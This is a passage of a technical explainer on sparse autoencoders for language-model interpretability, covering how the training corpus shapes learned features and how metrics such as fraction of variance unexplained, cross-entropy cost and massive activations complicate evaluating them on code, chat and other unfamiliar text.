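# Sparse autoencoders outside their training data: how reconstruction and feature use change on code, reasoning and other prompts

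## What a sparse autoencoder learns from its training text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, because a single direction often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a city or a tone of flattery. To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a chosen body of text, and the SAE learns to compress the resulting internal states. Other people then apply the SAE to their own prompts, such as chat messages, source code or clinical notes, and its list may lack directions for representing the internal states those prompts produce.

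### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, a token's state is a list of numbers called its activation vector. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, this vector has 1,536 entries. Most SAEs take as input either the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its result) or the output of an MLP (the feed-forward block inside a layer).

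Most neurons, the individual entries of an activation vector, represent more than one thing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) takes as its starting point. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and a direction generally involves many neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model uses more of these directions than the vector has entries. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more *almost* perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, and the small overlaps rarely cause much interference because only a few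 concepts are present at any one token. Each neuron would then contribute to many directions, which would explain why it responds to unrelated inputs.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is meant to recover the directions. It has many more units, called latents, than the activation vector has entries. In *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders*, published by the individual developer HuggingAnalist, each SAE has 24,576 latents, 16 for every entry of the vector.

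Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector at one token. The encoder gives latent $i$ a direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ and an offset $b_i$, and computes how strongly the latent fires:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The decoder gives the latent a second direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds up the contributions of all latents that fire, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

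$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The result $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, and the full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms. This is the version that Templeton and colleagues use:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\Big]$$

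The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that increases in proportion to how strongly each latent fires, which pushes most latents to zero. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, the SAE could reduce the penalty while keeping the same reconstruction by making $f_i$ tiny and $\mathbf{d}_i$ huge. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

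The training text enters the loss through $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$, the average over the activation vectors that this text produces. The loss contains no term for anything else the language model may represent.

### Four activation rules

Developers have since replaced the plain ReLU with other rules for deciding which latents are active. The rule determines whether the number of active latents can change when the autoencoder is tested on new text.

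With ReLU, every latent with a positive input fires. The L1 penalty keeps the number of active latents low on the training text, but this number varies from token to token and can shift on other text.

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of nonzero values per token at $k$ on any text, so no L1 penalty is needed.

BatchTopK keeps the largest feature activations across a whole batch of tokens, $k$ per token on average, so a difficult token can use more than $k$ features. This average is fixed only during training. Afterwards, the SAE normally applies a single threshold estimated from the training data, so the average can change on unfamiliar text.

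JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. The number of active latents can therefore vary between inputs.

On text that suits it poorly, a TopK SAE may reconstruct activations less accurately or use different latents, but the number of active latents stays the same. A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE may activate twice as many latents as usual on the same text, or half as many.

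### Why frequency decides what enters the dictionary

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and a simple model of training shows which features they come to represent. Suppose that activation vectors are made of separate features, that feature $i$ occurs at a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and that one latent is enough to reconstruct it. Each occurrence of a feature adds an error of 1 to the loss if the feature has no latent, but only a sparsity penalty $c < 1$ if it has one. The first latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the average loss per token by $p_i(1-c)$, and a second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce it further. An SAE with $N$ latents minimizes its loss by assigning one to each of the $N$ most frequent features and none to rarer features.

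If, for example, a feature for the end of a code block occurred at one token in 200 in a programming corpus and one in 100,000 in a corpus of school-level web pages, a latent for it would reduce the training loss 500 times as much in the first corpus as in the second. In the second, the feature would compete for a latent with everything else that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. How well the language model itself handles code blocks does not affect whether the autoencoder learns this latent.

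The model above is too simple in at least two ways. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's size, so a rare feature that moves the activation vector a long way can still get its own latent. Also, some common features span a continuum of directions rather than a single one, and each additional latent for such a feature reduces the error a little more. An SAE may therefore keep assigning latents to that feature when, under the model above, it would have moved on to a rarer one.

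The limited evidence available fits the frequency argument. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with about 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London on request, but the SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. It also had few latents specific to biological weapons. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Trenton Bricken and colleagues report adding synthetic text on that topic to the SAE's training mix. Before the change, the most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. Afterwards, the most useful latent for predicting harmful biology prompts fired on discussions of modifying pathogens, and another fired on the dispersal of viral particles. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, and it rests on a few examples rather than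 a count, but it is fairly direct evidence for the frequency argument because the language model stayed the same. A forum post, *domain specific saes*, reports a similar result for mathematics. Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from gave the latents of specialised SAEs higher scores for mathematical content.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order but different starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3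 8B, the share was 30%. Across the nine SAEs they trained on Pythia-160M in all, the latents that fired most often tended to appear in every SAE and the rarest in just one. This is roughly what the frequency argument predicts, although many of the unshared latents also fired often. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with one another more than TopK SAEs did. A comparison of dictionaries from two corpora therefore needs a baseline of two SAEs trained on the same corpus with different seeds, because ordinary training noise could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the text.

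### What FineWeb-Edu contains

FineWeb-Edu is a public corpus of web pages that a classifier selected for educational value. The pages come from FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024).

To build the classifier, Hugging Face had the language model Llama 3 70B Instruct score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The prompt awards points one at a time, from the first, for any basic information on an educational topic, to the fifth, for text outstandingly suited to teaching at primary or grade-school level. Hugging Face chose school level so that the scores would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. It then trained a linear regression on 410,000 of the scores, using an embedding (a numerical summary) of each page as input, and ran it over all of FineWeb.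 Pages with a rounded score of 3 or more went into FineWeb-Edu, which contains 1.3 trillion tokens. On held-out pages, the classifier matched Llama's decisions at that threshold with an F1 score of 82%, so a fair number of pages near the boundary are on the wrong side of it. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's long account of the project, also describes a looser edition of 5.4 trillion tokens.

The filter shifts the mix of topics as expected. When Penedo and colleagues clustered 50,000 pages from each corpus, FineWeb-Edu had more on education, teaching, history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and less on business, finance, law, film, theatre, travel and real estate. A hobbyist's account of training SAEs, *making an llm interpretability playground*, suggests that the filter may also affect the dictionary. Completions for the features were formal and educational even when the feature's title gave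 no reason for it, and the author switched to the unfiltered FineWeb. This is anecdotal evidence from one project, without a controlled comparison.

The amount of code and mathematics in FineWeb is harder to determine. Its pipeline discards any page that contains a curly bracket. This rule removed 2.8% of tokens when the team tested it alone on one snapshot. Curly brackets are common in C, Java and JavaScript, and in LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting formulas. Two other rules drop pages where few lines end in punctuation or most lines are very short, and program listings probably fail both. FineWeb-Edu is selected from the pages that remain, so it lacks the discarded pages too.

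Yet within that remainder the filter seems to favour technical text. Penedo and colleagues trained language models of 1.71 billion parameters on each corpus and measured their perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better), on a range of domains:

| Test text | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research papers (RedPajama) | 32.3 | 23.4 |
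| Wikipedia, fields of mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Source code (GitHub) | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| General web pages (C4) | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |

The gain is large for papers and small for code. These figures compare two corpora and don't show what share of FineWeb-Edu is code or mathematics, since a model can improve on GitHub files because it has read more tutorials. Developers who want a model to be strong at mathematics add mathematical text separately. For example, the training mix of the language model *EngGPT2* (2026) combines FineWeb-Edu with FineMath, a 34-billion-token corpus of mathematical web pages. An SAE trained only on FineWeb-Edu will probably learn many features for expository and scientific prose, but few for slang, commerce and most programming languages.

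### Which public SAEs saw which text

Few public SAEs are trained on FineWeb-Edu alone. In the clearest case for a trained language model, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained one on each layer of Pythia-160M for *From Noise to Narrative*. EleutherAI's *sae-SmolLM2-135M-64x* covers ten MLP layers of SmolLM2-135M, another small model. It was probably trained on the same kind of text, because a companion set of SAEs uses a deduplicated sample of FineWeb-Edu. However, that companion set is for a control copy of the model with random weights.

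Most of the other autoencoders used either RedPajama or the Pile, an older composite corpus. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, produced many of them, including those in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, and *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*. A typical older example is *1-RES-SM* on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents.

| SAE | Language model | Training text of the SAE | Sparsity from |
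| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suresh and colleagues | Pythia-160M | FineWeb-Edu | L1 penalty |
| HuggingAnalist | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 million tokens of mathematical reasoning, safety and jailbreak prompts, and FineWeb-Edu | L1 penalty |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | the Pile, 8 billion tokens | TopK |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B | RedPajama v2, 8 billion tokens | TopK |
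| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | RedPajama v2, about 8.5 billion tokens | TopK |
| Neuronpedia | Pythia-70M | the Pile, deduplicated | ReLU |

The dataset labels are easy to misread. The Pile includes source code and scientific papers as well as web pages, so an SAE trained on it has code in its training data. The first RedPajama corpus also combines several sources, but RedPajama v2 contains only Common Crawl snapshots. EleutherAI's training library, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, defaults to another dataset, SmolLM2-135M-10B, so an SAE trained with the default settings is not necessarily a FineWeb-Edu SAE.

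### Unusual for the SAE, or unusual for the model as well

Every SAE depends on two training sets, the text used to train the language model and the text used to train the SAE. "Out of distribution" can mean outside either one, and people often don't say which.

The SAEs of Suresh and colleagues, for example, were trained on FineWeb-Edu, while the language model, Pythia-160M, was trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, which includes code. When the model processes a JavaScript file, its activation vectors therefore contain orderly features for which the SAE's dictionary may have no direction. The resulting error comes from the SAE rather than the language model, and training the SAE on some code should remove much of it.

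Suresh and colleagues also shuffled the words of ordinary paragraphs and found that more latents fired. They attribute this to the language model, which they think activates more concepts as its input loses structure. But neither the language model nor the SAE was trained on much text like this, and the activation vectors may be unusual. The encoder is therefore also working outside the range on which it learned when latents should fire, and some of the extra latents could be firing in error. The count of active latents cannot distinguish these explanations. Training a second SAE on shuffled text would help, because errors caused by unfamiliar input should mostly disappear, while a real change in the language model should still show up.

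A prompt can be familiar to one model but not to another. The special markers that separate the turns of a chat are routine for a chat-trained model and close to meaningless for its base model. If an SAE is trained on web pages, its training text lacks these markers whichever model it is used with.

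## How to measure the effect of a change of text

An SAE trained on web pages can get different reconstruction scores on source code even if it handles both kinds of text equally well. A change of text also changes how widely the activation vectors vary and how many of them are extreme, and either change can affect the usual scores. Comparing reconstruction error on the two kinds of text is therefore not enough to measure how much accuracy the SAE loses on code.

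### Error as a share of the variance

An SAE can have a lower raw error on code than on web pages but a higher relative error, which is the raw error divided by the variance of the activation vectors. Variance here means the average squared distance from the mean vector. Suppose that an SAE trained on web pages has an average squared error of 20 on new web pages and 15 on code, and that the variance is 100 on web pages and 60 on code. The SAE then misses 20/100 = 20% of the variation on web pages and 15/60 = 25% on code.

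This relative error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t-\mathbf{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}_t\|^2}$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens of the evaluation text, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation vector. Explained variance is one minus FVU, so in the example it falls from 80% to 75%. An SAE that always returned the mean would have an FVU of 1.

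FVU can also exceed 1. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) trained a TopK SAE on the image vectors of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The SAE's FVU was 0.22 on the original CLIP and 1.28 on a version fine-tuned to classify images. In this case the model changed, not the kind of input, but sufficiently unfamiliar text could also raise FVU above 1.

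FVU is limited because it does not depend on which latents produce the reconstruction, as the same experiments show. When Morelli and colleagues added a penalty that kept the fine-tuned vectors close to the original ones, FVU stayed at 0.23, but only 67% of the original features remained in use. An SAE's FVU could likewise stay the same on new text even if the SAE used a rather different set of latents.

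### Which mean to subtract

The mean in the denominator can come from the SAE's training text or from the evaluation text. If the two texts are alike, the choice hardly matters. If they differ, the two denominators are related as follows, with all averages taken over the evaluation text:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{train}}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{eval}}\|^2 + \|\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{eval}}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{train}}\|^2$$

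The training mean therefore gives a larger denominator and a lower FVU. In the example, suppose the mean vector on code is at a squared distance of 15 from the mean vector on web pages. With the training mean, the denominator for code is 60 + 15 = 75 and FVU is 15/75 = 0.20, the same as on web pages, so none of the loss of accuracy appears in the score.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) and *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both subtract the training mean. This is harmless when the test text resembles the training text. When the text changes, the evaluation mean is safer, since it prevents the SAE's score from rising merely because code vectors lie in a different region from web vectors.

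A third version appears in a study of SAEs for medical text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define explained variance as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x})}$$

This formula also subtracts the mean from the error, so an offset that is the same at every token does not count as error. If 5 of the 15 units of error on code came from such an offset, the formula would give 1 − 10/60 = 83% explained variance instead of 75%. Two papers that use different formulas can therefore report different values of "variance explained" for identical reconstructions. A constant offset is plausible on new text because training fits the decoder's constant vector to the old text.

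### Cosine similarity and the number of active latents

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the original vector and its reconstruction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|}$$

Researchers compute the cosine similarity between each activation $\mathbf{x}$ and its reconstruction, then average it over tokens. This measure cannot detect a reconstruction that points in the right direction but is too short. If an SAE returned exactly $0.8\,\mathbf{x}$ at every token, the cosine would be 1. L1 penalties tend to cause this fault, which O'Neill and colleagues call shrinkage.

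Cosine similarity can also be high for a useless reconstruction, which is a bigger problem. Suppose every activation vector consists of a common part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 3 that differs from token to token and averages to zero. An SAE that returned only the common part would have an FVU of 1, because it would capture nothing that distinguishes one token from another. Its cosine similarity would still be $10/\sqrt{109} \approx 0.96$. A fall of one or two hundredths on new text can therefore reflect a much worse reconstruction. Subtracting the mean from both vectors before computing the similarity helps.

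L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[\,\#\{i : f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0\}\,\big]$$

Except in TopK SAEs, L0 can change with the text, which makes FVU hard to interpret on its own. Measurements by Delisle and Tan give a rough idea of how FVU varies with L0. They ran SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on broad text for its Gemma 2 models, on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 16,384 latents had an FVU of 0.245 with 42 latents active per token. Another SAE of the same size, with 82 active, had an FVU of 0.206. If an SAE's L0 doubled on new text while its FVU stayed the same, the SAE would have become less efficient, but FVU alone would not show this.

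L0 drifts in practice. For example, one of the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B was released with a label of 100 active latents but averaged 114 on WikiText-103. The difference may come from the articles or from the short 128-token contexts in the test. L0 also doesn't show which latents fire or whether they fire correctly, and a latent that doesn't fire in a small sample may just fire rarely.

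### Damage to the language model's predictions

FVU treats every unit of squared error alike, though the language model may depend heavily on some directions and barely on others. To measure the effect on the model, researchers splice the reconstruction in: they replace the activation vector at one layer with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, run the remaining layers as usual and measure how well the model predicts the next token. The measure is cross-entropy (CE), the average of $-\log p$ over tokens, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cost of splicing is the rise in this number:

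$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{x})$$

For a GPT-2 SAE that Delisle and Tan trained and tested on WikiText-103, cross-entropy rose from 3.96 to 4.04, an increase of about 8% in perplexity.

Loss recovered puts this cost on a scale between two fixed points. At 0%, the activation vector is replaced by zeros (zero-ablation), and at 100% it is left as it was:

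$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{x})}{\mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{0}) - \mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{x})}$$

Loss recovered divides the loss added by the SAE by the loss added by zeroing the activations, and subtracts the result from 1. The divisor changes with the text, so equal scores can hide different amounts of damage. In an invented example, cross-entropy on web pages is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.2 with the SAE and 11.0 with zeros, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/8 = 97.5%. On code, the three values are 1.2, 1.5 and 13.2, and loss recovered is also 1 − 0.3/12 = 97.5%, although the SAE adds 50% more loss than on web pages. A comparison between texts should therefore include all three cross-entropies.

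The plain rise in cross-entropy isn't fully comparable between texts either. A model predicts many tokens in code, such as closing brackets, almost with certainty, and a moderate error in the activation vector won't change those predictions much. These tokens lower the average rise even if the damage at the remaining tokens is severe.

FVU and the spliced model's cross-entropy can also rank SAEs in opposite orders. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan compared an ordinary SAE with one trained on whitened activations, which are rescaled so that their main directions vary by similar amounts. Whitening raised FVU from 0.00040 to 0.00096 but lowered the spliced model's cross-entropy from 2.50 to 2.46. Both FVUs are suspiciously small, and the reason matters for comparisons between texts.

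### One direction can hold most of the variance

In many language models, early feed-forward layers produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions, typically including the first. These values turn the affected tokens into attention sinks, which receive attention from the rest of the text largely regardless of which tokens they are. The values are so large that most of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined.

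Suppose PC1 holds 90% of the variance and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly, but the SAE's FVU on the remaining variance is 0.40. Its total FVU is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. The SAE's explained variance would be 96%, even though it misses 40% of the variance outside PC1.

The general formula follows from the fact that squared errors along perpendicular directions add up. With $w_1$ for PC1's share of the variance, and "content" for everything perpendicular to PC1,

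$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

If the error along PC1 is negligible, content FVU is about total FVU divided by $1-w_1$. This approximation held to within 0.2% in the measurements below. Delisle and Tan trained the TopK SAEs used in those measurements, with 64 active latents, on five million tokens of WikiText-103 and tested them on its held-out articles.

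| Language model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.22 |

The Qwen SAE has the best total FVU and the worst content FVU. The content error also affects the language model. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training the Qwen SAE and added it back to the output, explained variance rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%, but the increase in cross-entropy caused by splicing fell by 44%.

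Total FVU can mislead when the text changes, because PC1's share, $w_1$, depends on the evaluation text. If content FVU worsens from 0.40 on web pages to 0.60 on some other text, while PC1's share grows from 90% to 95%, total FVU falls from 0.04 to 0.03 and the SAE appears to have improved. Content FVU avoids this problem if it is computed with the same PC1 direction for both texts.

PC1 still matters to the model. When Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B, cross-entropy rose from 2.6 to 8.4. This complicates the use of loss recovered, because zero-ablation removes PC1 along with everything else. An SAE that restored PC1 and little more would probably recover a large part of the loss.

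The problem is smaller in some SAEs. Content FVU was typically only 2–5% above total FVU for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B) and OpenAI's SAEs on GPT-2. Preprocessing partly explains the small gap. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation vector before encoding it, and for one dictionary the ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 1.03 on the rescaled vectors but 10.9 on the original ones.

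### Short prompts, start markers and chat templates

A text has only a few massive activations, whatever its length, so they make up a larger share of a short prompt. As a rough model, suppose that the massive tokens in a context together contribute $M$ times as much variance as one ordinary token. PC1's share of the variance in a context of $n$ tokens is then about $M/(M+n)$. Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for Pythia-160M at three context lengths, again on WikiText-103. Judging by its size, the SAE is probably one of those EleutherAI trained on the Pile.

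| Context length | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 tokens | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 tokens | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 tokens (several texts joined) | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

With $M$ = 1,000, the rough model gives 89%, 66% and 33%, very close to the measured shares. Total FVU varies by a factor of five across the three lengths, while content FVU hardly changes. Extrapolating the model to a 20-token question gives a PC1 share of 98%. With a content FVU of 0.19, total FVU would then be about 0.004, about thirty times lower than for the long contexts. Someone comparing short chat messages with full web pages could mistake this low FVU for excellent generalisation to chat.

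For some SAEs, very large vectors instead make reconstruction look worse than it is on most tokens. The developers of Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, excluded extremely large vectors from training. On layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, one of these SAEs had a total FVU of 1.02 over all tokens of WikiText-103, but 0.24 after Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest vectors, or about one token per 128-token context. Short prompts have a higher proportion of such tokens, so this SAE would appear to fail badly on chat even if it reconstructed every ordinary word well.

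Researchers often drop the first token from the evaluation, but this works only for some models. In 128-token contexts, it cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 92% to 88% in Pythia-160M, and the share stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A cutoff on vector length is more dependable, as long as it is the same for every text in the comparison.

Formatting can have a similar effect. Many tokenizers put a special marker at the beginning of a text. Without this marker, PC1's share in Gemma-2-2B fell from 77% to 9% on the same articles. If an SAE reconstructed PC1 perfectly and had a content FVU of 0.20 in both cases, removing the marker would raise its total FVU from about 0.05 to 0.18. Raw web text and chat prompts often differ in whether they include this marker.

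Chat templates add further markers around each message. If a template contributes 15 tokens and the user's question has 20, 43% of the tokens in the average belong to the template. A high FVU could mean that the SAE reconstructs questions badly, or only that its training data didn't include the markers. Researchers can separate these explanations by scoring the template tokens on their own and by running web text, cut to the same length as the question, inside the same template. For similar reasons, O'Neill and colleagues kept only tokens beyond a fixed position in each context when they analysed their SAEs' errors.

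### When the new text is simply harder

Even with prompt length and formatting under control, FVU may rise because the new text is harder to compress for any method. Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem with different prediction tasks. They trained SAEs on the average activation over a passage. Some of these SAEs reconstructed that average, and others predicted the average of a neighbouring passage, which is much harder because the SAE never receives the neighbour as input. To compare them, they divided each SAE's explained variance by that of a reference with the same inputs and targets:

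$$\text{normalised explained variance} = \frac{1-\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{SAE}}}{1-\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{ref}}}$$

For predicting the neighbour, the reference is a dense network (one with no sparsity constraint) of width 1,024. For reconstructing the input, the reference is a perfect copy, which has an explained variance of 100%, so the normalised score equals ordinary explained variance. This applies to the 93.8% they report for their reconstructing SAE, which was trained on a billion tokens of the Pile.

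The ratio could be used to correct for a change of text if the dense reference has limited capacity, though Wang and colleagues did not use it this way. Suppose that on web pages the SAE explains 80% of the variance and the reference explains 90%, a ratio of 0.89. On code, the SAE explains 75%. If the reference also falls, to 84%, the ratio is still 0.89, and code is probably just harder to compress. If the reference instead rises to 93%, the ratio drops to 0.81, and the loss is specific to the SAE. The reference should be fitted separately to each kind of text, because the change would also affect a reference fitted only to web pages.

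### Better reconstruction with worse detection

A low FVU doesn't guarantee that an SAE is useful for a given purpose. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used latents as inputs to a simple classifier that distinguishes AI-written from human-written text. They started from Gemma Scope SAEs and trained them further on COLING, a large collection of both kinds of text. One set of SAEs reconstructed the activations of the ordinary Gemma 2 2B, and another reconstructed those of a copy they had fine-tuned to detect AI text. The table gives FVU and L0 across four layers, and F1 scores on new documents from sources seen in training and on a test set from different sources.

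| Basis of the detector | FVU | L0 | F1, familiar sources | F1, different sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAEs on the ordinary model | 11–15% | 49–74 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| SAEs on the fine-tuned model | 3–5% | 7–40 | 97.5 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuned model without SAEs | – | – | 98.0 | 75.2 |

The SAEs with the lower FVU did much worse on unfamiliar sources, though better on familiar ones. Dugan and colleagues take this as a sign that reconstruction scores can fail to predict usefulness. However, the two sets of SAEs reconstruct different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction quality. FVU measures how closely an SAE reconstructs a model's activations, regardless of how useful they are. The fine-tuned model itself reached only 75.2 on the unfamiliar sources, so its SAEs seem to have accurately reproduced a model that generalises poorly.

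The low L0 suggests that the fine-tuned model's activations are also simpler and so easier to reconstruct. Monotonous text could lower FVU in the same way, even if the dictionary has not improved.

### Two SAEs on the same evaluation text

The most direct way to isolate the effect of the training text is to keep the evaluation text fixed and change the SAE. Train one SAE on web pages and another on code, with the same language model, layer, activation rule, number of latents and amount of training data. Then score both on the same held-out code:

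$$\text{cost of web training} = \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{web SAE}}(\text{code}) - \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{code SAE}}(\text{code})$$

In the example at the start, the web SAE's FVU rose from 0.20 on web pages to 0.25 on code. If the code SAE scores 0.24 on code, nearly all of that rise comes from code being harder to reconstruct. If it scores 0.17, training on web pages instead of code adds 0.08 to the FVU on code. This is more than the rise of 0.05 because, in this case, code is easier to reconstruct than web pages for an SAE that has learned the features of code.

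Variance, prompt length and formatting are now the same for both SAEs, so they can't cause the difference. Massive activations also distort the comparison less. If PC1 holds 90% of the variance and both SAEs reconstruct it perfectly, FVUs of 0.25 and 0.17 on the remaining variance might become total FVUs of 0.025 and 0.017, but their ratio is unchanged.

The SAEs being compared have to match in L0 on the evaluation text, not just on their own training text. Where they can't, researchers train several SAEs at different sparsities and compare the curves of FVU against L0. O'Neill and colleagues did this with SAEs trained on medical text and Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance across all L0 values. The comparison is imperfect because the Gemma Scope SAEs come from a separate project, whose training runs may have differed in more than the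 text.

Scoring both SAEs on web pages as well as code gives a two-by-two table. Researchers have used this design with the Pile and chat data. If the code SAE scores better on both kinds of text, it is probably just a better SAE. If the training text matters, each SAE should score better than the other on the kind of text it was trained on.

Random starting weights have little effect on the FVU part of this comparison. Across five seeds on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found a content FVU of 0.1406 with a standard deviation of 0.0003. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it was 0.323 with a standard deviation of 0.008 across three seeds. A gap of 0.08 would be much larger than this variation between seeds.

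Differences between seeds matter far more for a comparison of latents. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much cross-entropy rises when one of them is set to zero. In five models with a dominant PC1, only 5–11% of the top 50 had a match in an SAE trained on the same text with another seed, compared with 47–63% of all latents. PC1 is again the cause, because a TopK SAE can build this direction from many different combinations of partly aligned latents, and each training run finds its own. An SAE trained on web pages and one trained on code could therefore share almost none of their most important latents even if the training text made no difference. After Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine with PC1 was 0.01 or more, the share of the top 50 with a match rose to 77.5–96%.

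## From one web corpus to another

The smallest change in text is from one collection of web pages to another. Seonglae Cho of University College London studied this change in two linked projects. The first compares the dictionaries that SAEs learn from different corpora, and the second tests whether text sampled from the language model itself is a better training corpus than web text. Neither project included an SAE trained on FineWeb-Edu. The closest corpus used was FineWeb, the unfiltered dataset from which FineWeb-Edu was drawn.

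### How many latents two dictionaries share

To check whether two SAEs have learned the same latents, researchers usually compare decoder directions. For latent $i$ of SAE A, the best candidate in SAE B is the one whose direction has the highest cosine similarity:

$$m_i = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}_i^A, \mathbf{d}_j^B)$$

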